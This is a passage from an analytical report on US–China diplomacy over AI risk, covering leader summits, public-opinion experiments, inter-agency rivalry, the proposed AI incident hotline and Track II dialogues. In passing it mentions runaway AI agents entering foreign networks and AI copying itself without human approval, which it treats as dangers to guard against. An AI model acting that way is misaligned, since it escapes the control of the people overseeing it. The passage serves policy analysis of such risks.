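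Official US–China talks on AI also began with the leaders, when Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to open a channel on AI. The incident channel came out of a summit too. Only leaders can easily combine subjects that belong to different ministries, such as chips and tariffs, and only they can promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

### Hawks, doves and American voters

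In political science, hawks are leaders who favour confrontation and doves are leaders who favour compromise. According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China. Richard Nixon had attacked communism for decades, so few Americans could accuse him of being soft on it when he visited Beijing in 1972.

Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested this idea in an experiment on a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in spring 2017. Participants read about a fictional President Richards, who faced very tense relations with China in 2027, particularly over the Arctic. Some read that he was a hawk and others that he was a dove. Half then learned that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half that he had changed nothing.

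Compared with changing nothing, the gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 points for a hawk, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. If the four groups had about 300 people each, the margin of error is roughly 11 points either way, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Mattes and Weeks then told people how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, both the hawk and the dove lost support, the dove more so. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained support but the dove still lost some. People were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and the gesture also made the hawk look more moderate.

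The experiment was about troops, and limits on AI may be more popular. In 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. A deal with China would probably be less popular than a domestic rule, but a president of either kind would start with more public support than Richards did.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that a dovish president can also get an arms treaty approved by spending more on defence in areas the treaty doesn't cover. When Barack Obama wanted the Senate to approve a nuclear treaty with Russia in 2010, his administration promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the American nuclear weapons complex. A president who wanted approval for an AI agreement might similarly offer more money for military AI, which would undo some of the easing of rivalry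 that the agreement was meant to bring.

### How the other side sees a hawk

Leaders who want an agreement must win support at home and also get the rival to respond. In 2021, researchers asked about 4,600 Americans to imagine that a Russian leader had closed military bases in the Arctic. In one scenario, the United States was the stronger side there and Russia closed one of its seven bases. About 46% wanted to close American bases in return if the Russian leader was a dove, compared with about 30% if he was a hawk. People doubted that the hawk wanted peace. Closing five bases increased support for responding in kind to either leader, but didn't clearly reduce the hawk's disadvantage.

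When Russia was the stronger side and closed only one base, fewer than 20% wanted to respond in kind, regardless of who led Russia. A country that feels weaker may therefore ignore a small gesture even if it believes the gesture is sincere. If Chinese officials reason the same way, they may discount small American concessions on AI as long as the United States has far more computing power.

Rivals may also have a reason to help a dove. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (Clare 2013) found that adversaries concede more to doves who face a hawkish opposition, because a refusal might bring the hawks to power.

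### Do the experiments apply to China?

Chinese voters can't remove Xi, so the results don't apply directly to China. Goldfien argues that hawks' advantage in making peace reverses in autocracies. Doves there can act boldly because they don't need to convince the public, while hawks have the power to make peace but seldom want to. Some autocrats answer to senior officials, but those officials know a lot about foreign affairs, so they learn little about whether a deal is wise from a leader's reputation for toughness.

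On this theory, the best pair is a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove, such as Reagan and Gorbachev, or Israel's prime minister Menachem Begin and Sadat. Goldfien chose two cases in which such a pair succeeded, so the cases can't show how often similar pairs fail. Xi has built up China's armed forces and put military pressure on Taiwan, so he doesn't look like a dove. Goldfien thinks a dovish leader emerging in Beijing could matter as much as a hawkish one in the West.

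Chinese leaders pay some attention to public opinion. They often tell foreign governments that popular nationalism limits what they can concede, although this claim is also convenient in a negotiation. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2018) used a survey experiment in China to test how leaders could make it easier to back down in an imaginary conflict with Japan. The results suggest that leaders could reduce public opposition to backing down by stressing the economic costs of war, appealing to China's peaceful identity or accepting United Nations mediation. American military threats could make the public more hostile.

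Few Chinese people are likely to feel as strongly about model testing as about disputed islands, so Xi probably has more freedom to compromise on AI. But he could lose some of that freedom if Washington publicly threatened China to make it accept a standard.

### What Trump accepts and what he refuses

On 24 September, before his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit produced the incident channel. On 19 November he said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails, and he told the APEC leaders the same day that the United States would not allow regulation to stifle AI.

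In his APEC remarks, according to Anadolu, Trump called AI the biggest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and said people had to watch it and be very careful. He thought it was almost completely good but had some bad elements.

Reports differ on whether Trump opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach, like Anadolu, give the word as "globalist". The difference matters because a president who objects only to globalist regulation could still support strict rules at home.

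The word "globalist" fits the Trump administration's earlier statements. In September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI. But Trump has also opposed strong domestic rules. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Either word therefore describes his policy fairly well.

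Trump can accept guardrails and reject regulation without contradicting himself, because nothing he has agreed to would let an official stop an American company from releasing a model. The incident channel and the rule on military operations apply to governments, and the September accord with AI companies is voluntary. China could probably get more agreements of this kind from him, but he would have to change his mind to accept a joint rule that required developers to pass a test before release.

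### What Xi wants from AI

Xi has asked for more cooperation than Trump has. In Shenzhen, he urged the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control, EconoTimes reported. He also told APEC leaders that the digital economy and AI were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and promised $20 million for APEC cooperation, IANS reported.

At home, Xi's government stresses development much more. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that China must become self-reliant in AI and that AI brought unprecedented risks. That August the government set a target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

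Chinese leaders usually present safety and development as goals that support each other. This lets them regulate AI without seeming to slow it down, but leaves unclear which goal would take priority if a safety test delayed an important model. Self-reliance may also make verification harder, because a country trying to stop depending on American technology will be reluctant to install American monitoring devices in its data centres. It could still compare test results or send a warning.

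### Calls at the United Nations

Other leaders have asked both countries to slow down. At the UN in September 2026, world leaders called for reining in the race to build superintelligence. Brakel's institute welcomed their calls for pacing, coordination and helping poorer countries acquire skills and equipment, but said practical solutions were needed. Later that month, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York asked states to start negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in November, under an existing convention on conventional weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia could block the negotiations alone.

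Smaller states can still influence what the great powers discuss. In 1958, Ireland proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. It helped a great deal that the United States and the Soviet Union already wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely, but no country that has them has joined it.

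Leaders of other countries can also bring the rivals together. American and Chinese representatives shared a stage at the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi agreed to open their channel. The Netherlands and Japan have more direct influence because chipmakers need their machinery. The Irish example suggests that the others could look for a rule that Washington and Beijing both have reasons to want, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists.

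### When a leader leaves

American AI policy changed quickly in 2025. Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to report large training runs and share the results of safety tests with the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January, within hours of taking office. In February, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States refused to.

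Some of Biden's policies survived. The testing centre at NIST kept working under a new name, and by 2026 it was examining unreleased models for Trump's administration. The agreement with Xi on nuclear weapons was still in place in mid-2026. The Geneva talks on AI lapsed, but the change of president can't be the whole reason, since the two sides had held only one session in the eight months before Biden left.

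Monitoring helps an agreement survive a change of leader. A Chinese official considering a long agreement has to think about Trump's successor, who will take office in January 2029. Suppose the official thinks there is an 80% chance that Trump would keep a promise to hold back powerful models, but only a 50% chance that the next president would. In the trust game without monitoring, cooperation requires a chance of at least 2/3, so China should cooperate with Trump and stop when he leaves. If China could detect cheating within three months, the threshold would be 1/3, and China could keep cooperating under either president.

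Even a treaty gives limited protection, because a national leader can withdraw from it. Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. A year earlier, he had left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. That agreement was easier to leave because it was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved.

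The peace between Egypt and Israel lasted much better. Islamist extremists assassinated Sadat in October 1981, before Israel had finished withdrawing from the Sinai Peninsula. Israel still completed the withdrawal the following April, and Goldfien notes that the two countries have avoided war for 47 years. Each had gained something it would lose by breaking the peace. Egypt had regained the Sinai, and Israel no longer faced its strongest Arab enemy.

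China's promises depend on one person too. Xi, who is 73, has had no term limit as president since 2018 and has no obvious successor, so American officials can't know who would inherit his commitments or when. The incident channel would be easier to pass on to a new leader than the minimal guardrails, because officials can run the channel and learn to rely on it, while a new leader could change what counts as "minimal".

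## How ministries and militaries slow cooperation

Once two presidents have agreed to talk about AI, officials decide who attends the talks, how to define the key terms and who answers urgent calls at night. They can delay an agreement, or leave it with little content, without openly opposing it.

### Bargaining inside a government

In 1972 the American political scientists Graham Allison and Morton Halperin argued that a government's policy usually results from bargaining among the officials who run its agencies. An official's job affects what he worries about, so a trade official notices lost exports where an admiral notices a threat to ships. These officials may settle on a policy that none of them would have chosen alone.

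Halperin's example was American missile defence. In 1967 the military chiefs wanted a large system to stop Soviet missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the Soviets would build more missiles to get through it. President Johnson didn't want to break with either side, and he feared that Republicans would call him weak on defence. In the end, McNamara gave a speech that argued against a large system and then announced a small one to defend against China.

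In 1988, Robert Putnam compared a negotiator to someone playing at two tables. The negotiator bargains with the other government at one table, and at the other with the legislature, agencies and interest groups whose support he needs at home. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. Some officials in each government already wanted the policy that foreign governments were asking for, and the deal helped them win the argument at home. Divisions inside a government can therefore help an agreement as well as block it.

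Suppose American and Chinese negotiators are deciding how soon a government must send a warning after it learns of an AI incident. American agencies would accept any limit of 12 hours or more, and Chinese agencies any limit up to 48 hours, so both sides could accept anything from 12 to 48 hours. If an American spy agency then insists on at least 72 hours to check that no warning reveals a secret, no limit is acceptable to both sides' agencies, even if the negotiators themselves agree on one.

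### The wrong people in Geneva

At the Geneva talks of May 2024, American technical experts met Chinese officials who mainly wanted relief from export controls. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. A senior Chinese participant was Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America. China had assigned the talks to diplomats who deal with the United States every day, and for them export controls were probably the most important question about AI.

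Accounts of the meeting differ. MacCarthy and Schonander say it focused on military AI, not on the extreme risks that Singer describes. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the meeting with producing the agreement on nuclear weapons six months later. If that is right, sending diplomats was less of a mistake than it seems, because diplomats can negotiate a one-sentence principle even though they can't compare ways of testing a model.

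MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to send senior officials together with technical experts. In July 2026 they reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the most powerful men in the Communist Party, who would have given the Chinese team authority but no technical knowledge. But trade negotiators led both teams in New York that September, so the two sides were evenly matched, though not in AI expertise.

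Singer suggests that American officials consult developers before the talks, since developers know the models best and can point out what would reveal a trade secret. Developers also have an interest in steering the talks away from rules that would cost them money.

### Treasury against Commerce

In November 2026 two members of Trump's cabinet argued over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that some American officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denied it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the company on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to the firms on it. The Commerce Department leads the committee that decides which firms to list. The committee also includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, but it consults the Treasury only when appropriate, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation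 Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*.

Sources said that Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at a White House meeting on 5 November why Megaspeed wasn't on the list, and that Lutnick promised to look into it. The Commerce Department denied that the conversation took place. The sources also said that Lutnick had resisted action for a year because he feared escalating the trade war. Eight days after the meeting, Bessent complained on television that four departments and offices had favoured the listing for months but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

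On 16 November the Commerce Department issued the new restrictions on China's access to chips, but the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. Trump said that one of his advisers wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted "a blowup", and he understood both. Beijing called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" in response. AsiaOne reports that Bessent later played down the quarrel and said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

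Allison and Halperin's theory explains how Lutnick could delay a decision that other departments wanted, because his department controlled the list. It explains less well what he and Treasury Secretary Bessent each wanted. Bessent pushed for the tougher policy while running the AI talks with China, although one might expect a Treasury secretary to avoid upsetting markets. Curi and Caputo trace the two men's rivalry partly to Trump's transition, when both wanted to run the Treasury.

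The quarrel could affect the safety talks directly. The centre that tests frontier models is at NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, so Bessent needs experts who work for Lutnick. Chinese negotiators also have reason to ask whether one department could undo another's promise.

### Who handles AI in Beijing

Chinese agencies also divide responsibility for AI. The internet regulator writes the rules for chatbots, while the industry and science ministries promote the technology. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that the foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles nuclear weapons, is also formally responsible for AI. Washington has no equivalent and spreads the work across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

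China's arms control department knows how to negotiate a hotline but not how to test an AI model for dangerous biological capabilities, while its regulator knows more about testing than negotiating. If China sends only one of them to the dialogue, the Americans may again meet counterparts who lack the expertise to discuss the topics they came to raise.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI show how its agencies change each other's policies. In April, the internet regulator proposed requiring developers to ensure that their training data were true and accurate, which would have been almost impossible. Six other agencies, including the industry ministry and the economic planning commission, joined it in issuing the final version that July. This version only required developers to take effective steps to improve the data, and it no longer covered systems that they didn't offer to the public.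 Companies and scholars had also objected to the draft, so the other agencies may not be responsible for all of the changes.

Disagreements between ministries and militaries matter more in an emergency. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* (2026), a manual based partly on 15 years of simulations with Chinese participants, finds that differences between China's foreign ministry and military influenced how China handled the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision with an American surveillance aircraft.

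### Secrets from one's own side

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969. American delegates described Soviet missiles in some detail, using information from satellites. John Newhouse's *Cold Dawn* (1973) reports that a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, took an American aside and asked him to stop, because the civilians in Ogarkov's own delegation were not supposed to know such things. For years the two sides negotiated with American figures for Soviet weapons. When the Soviets supplied their own figures, during the talks on a second treaty, their chief negotiator remarked that this had reversed 400 years of Russian history.

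A negotiator who doesn't know what capabilities his own side has can't judge an offer, so he must keep asking the military, which may prefer no agreement. The first SALT agreements still took only two and a half years. American satellites could count missile silos, which made up for much of what the Soviet civilian negotiators didn't know about their own forces, but satellites can't show what an AI model can do.

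Secrecy within a government can also keep its diplomats from explaining an incident. China destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test on 11 January 2007, and its foreign ministry didn't confirm the test for 12 days. Some American officials suspected that the military hadn't told the diplomats. The Quincy manual warns that China's intelligence agencies work in separate channels and that junior officials avoid sending bad news upward. If a report about a runaway AI agent had to go through four levels of officials, and each level passed on bad news 80% of the time, the report would reach the top only 41% of the time.

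American officials face a similar problem. The NSA's threshold for dangerous hacking ability is classified, so Treasury officials can't simply compare it with China's.

### When the law limits contact

Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in NASA's annual funding law, has barred the agency from working bilaterally with China unless Congress authorises it. NASA can also proceed if it certifies to Congress in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the work won't leak sensitive technology or involve officials directly responsible for human rights abuses. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the clause, was worried about both.

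Officials sometimes restrict more than the law requires, because they may lose their jobs for approving a harmful request but rarely get into trouble for refusing a harmless one. In 2013 a NASA centre in California barred Chinese scientists from a conference on planets outside the solar system, citing a law that limits NASA's cooperation with China. Several astronomers announced a boycott. Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the law, wrote that it didn't apply to individual scientists, and NASA reversed the decision.

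The amendment hasn't prevented all cooperation on safety. In early 2021 NASA and its Chinese counterpart exchanged data on their spacecraft around Mars to reduce the risk of a collision. In 2025 a NASA official said that the Chinese agency had for the first time contacted NASA about a possible collision between satellites and offered to move its own. NASA had been sending such warnings for years. The AI incident channel would do something similar, and the two agencies managed this without warm relations or much shared technology.

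The Wolf Amendment has also covered the White House science office, which advises the president on AI. In 2011 that office took part in talks with Chinese officials, and Congress's auditors ruled that it had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. Justice Department lawyers had argued that Congress couldn't limit the president's diplomacy this way. The amendment doesn't name NIST, but Congress could write a similar one for AI testing if a scandal made contact with China unpopular, much as the spying accusations of 1999 ended the exchanges between nuclear laboratories.

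### Who would run the incident channel

By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent's Treasury leads on the American side and has discussed runaway agents and terrorist use of AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. But the channel has several possible hosts.

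| Possible hosts | What they offer | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team | Close access to both presidents | Technical staff |
| State Department's risk reduction centre and the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department | Experience with nuclear-armed rivals | Knowledge of AI incidents |
| The two countries' cybersecurity agencies | Staff who deal with break-ins every day | Authority to say whether an attack was deliberate |
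| The two militaries | An existing telephone link | A good record of answering |

The most developed model is the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, one of a pair that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The centres are staffed around the clock and exchange short messages in a fixed format. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that these messages concern weapons that the governments control. Information about an AI incident usually starts with a private company, which may not report it. She argues that a similar channel for AI would be pointless unless governments also regulated AI companies.

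A company may learn about an incident in the other country before its own government does. Bessent told Axios that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. A government-only channel would have carried a warning only if Anthropic had told Washington.

Godek and Elmgren would address this by adding industry representatives to the structure. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, while existing military links would handle physical dangers such as drones. This would bring in the right people, but more offices would have to agree before anyone could send a message.

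Suppose a developer takes 12 hours to decide to tell the government, and three agencies then take 6 hours each to approve a warning to China. The warning arrives after 30 hours if the agencies work one after another, and after 18 if they work at the same time. If a duty officer can send a first warning without approval, it arrives after the 12 hours the developer took to decide.

The trigger for an alert also affects the delay. If officials have to decide whether an incident is "serious", a spy agency that wants to keep a software flaw secret can argue that it isn't. A factual trigger, such as an AI agent entering a network in the other country without permission, leaves less to argue about, but it would also produce more warnings, many of them about trivial break-ins.

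### Why earlier calls went unanswered

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews what happened when Americans tried to reach China in earlier crises. The two countries had agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008.

| Year | Crisis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
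| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges radio messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | The Chinese military takes the call, and an American general reassures it |
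| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | US defence leaders can't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refuses the call |

Part of the explanation is bureaucratic. Freeman and McFarland write that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Junior officials who deal directly with a foreign government also risk accusations of foreign influence. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes a process in which the two sides give notice, agree to talk, and then schedule the call, with up to 48 hours for a response. It adds that the defence minister at the time had little power because he did not sit on the commission that runs the armed forces.

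Chinese leaders also sometimes choose not to answer hotline calls. Chinese strategists worry that a hotline encourages more American patrols near China by making them safer, and silence can also put pressure on Washington. China Brief concludes that Beijing answers only when it fears escalation, which fits the 2020 call. On the disputed border with India, where fighting can start suddenly, Chinese officers use local hotlines without the 48-hour procedure. This suggests that the delays elsewhere are at least partly a choice, and that better-trained staff wouldn't remove them.

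China may have more reason to use the AI channel. A warning that an American AI agent is loose in Chinese networks doesn't make American patrols easier, and ignoring it would mainly hurt China. Sending a warning about a Chinese system is harder, because an official would probably have to send one before the leadership had discussed it.

A written channel could help with both. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a line for AI incidents more than two years before the two governments agreed on one. Freeman and McFarland cite Ruhl's idea of a text-based hotline that lets the receiver confirm a message has arrived without giving a formal reply. A junior Chinese officer could then acknowledge a message by pressing a button, without seeming to speak for China. Regular drills would show whether junior officers were allowed to do this.

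### Scientists who carried ideas into governments

Experts outside government can sometimes reach officials who won't listen to a rival's diplomats. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the idea of nuclear arms control to a small group of American scientists and strategists at RAND, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the late 1950s they concluded that rivals who didn't trust each other could still make war less likely by limiting weapons that made it tempting to strike first. Several of them then joined or advised the Kennedy administration, including Jerome Wiesner, who became the president's science adviser.

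The idea reached Moscow partly through meetings between American and Soviet scientists. In June 1967 McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only speed up the arms race. Kosygin was indignant because he thought defence was plainly moral. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) found that scientists' influence depended on how a government worked. In Washington, scientists could easily find an official who would listen, but they had difficulty winning over the whole government. In Moscow, few people had access to the leader, but once he was convinced, policy could change quickly. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had such access to Gorbachev and encouraged him to stop nuclear tests.

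The scientists may get too much credit. Soviet leaders also feared losing a missile defence race to the Americans and wanted to save money. Ideas from abroad probably mattered most when they gave leaders a respectable reason to do what already suited them.

### What today's Track II talks have achieved

Unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West have multiplied. Kimmel's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* cites the consultancy Concordia AI's count of 12. In March 2024 scientists including Andrew Yao and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio met in Beijing and proposed red lines that AI should not cross, such as copying itself without human approval. Yao received his letter of praise from Xi three months later. In Evangelista's terms, he may be the kind of scientist who matters most in a centralised system.

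The longest-running dialogue on AI and national security, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, began in 2019. Baptista and Chen describe proposals that two participants published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the US and Chinese governments mean the same thing by the term. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

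The dialogue's participants had been discussing AI and nuclear weapons for years before Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Those discussions may have helped bring about the agreement, although each government also had its own reasons for it. The 2020 telephone call is a clearer success. Freeman and McFarland report that Track II participants told the Pentagon about China's fears, which helped the American general know what to say.

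People who have negotiated with China are less hopeful about official AI talks than those who attend unofficial ones, known as Track II. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former officials and six Track II participants to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. The former officials thought only two had a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the gap makes sense because Track II participants can agree on a good idea without needing their ministries' approval.

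In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, calls unofficial talks valuable but says they cannot replace direct contact between governments. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly told China Daily (2026), in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, that a "green light from the top" in Beijing matters. Official and unofficial talks probably work best together, with experts finding ideas that officials can use once their leaders allow it.

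### What agencies protect

Blaming agencies can excuse leaders too easily. The political scientist Stephen Krasner made this criticism of Allison in 1972, arguing that presidents choose the people who run the agencies and can overrule them. Trump could have settled the dispute over Megaspeed months earlier. He may have left it open more because of his own uncertainty over China than because of the Commerce Department.

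Officials who slow cooperation are sometimes right to do so. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge what the hackers intended. A lawyer who insisted on clearer terms would have delayed the announcement but might have improved the agreement. Lutnick's reported fear of a trade war was also reasonable, because China's limits on rare earths had hurt carmakers the year before.

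Agencies also retain knowledge that is lost when political leaders leave. Freeman and McFarland suggest appointing a nonpartisan coordinator for relations with China who would stay when the US president changed. They also regret the closure of research institutes that maintained contacts, including the one where they both used to work.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers show how long such routines can last. They kept working after the Soviet Union collapsed and Russia took over the Soviet center. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the notifications the treaty required. It said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Relations were worse than at any time since the Cold War, but neither government wanted the other to mistake a test for an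 attack.
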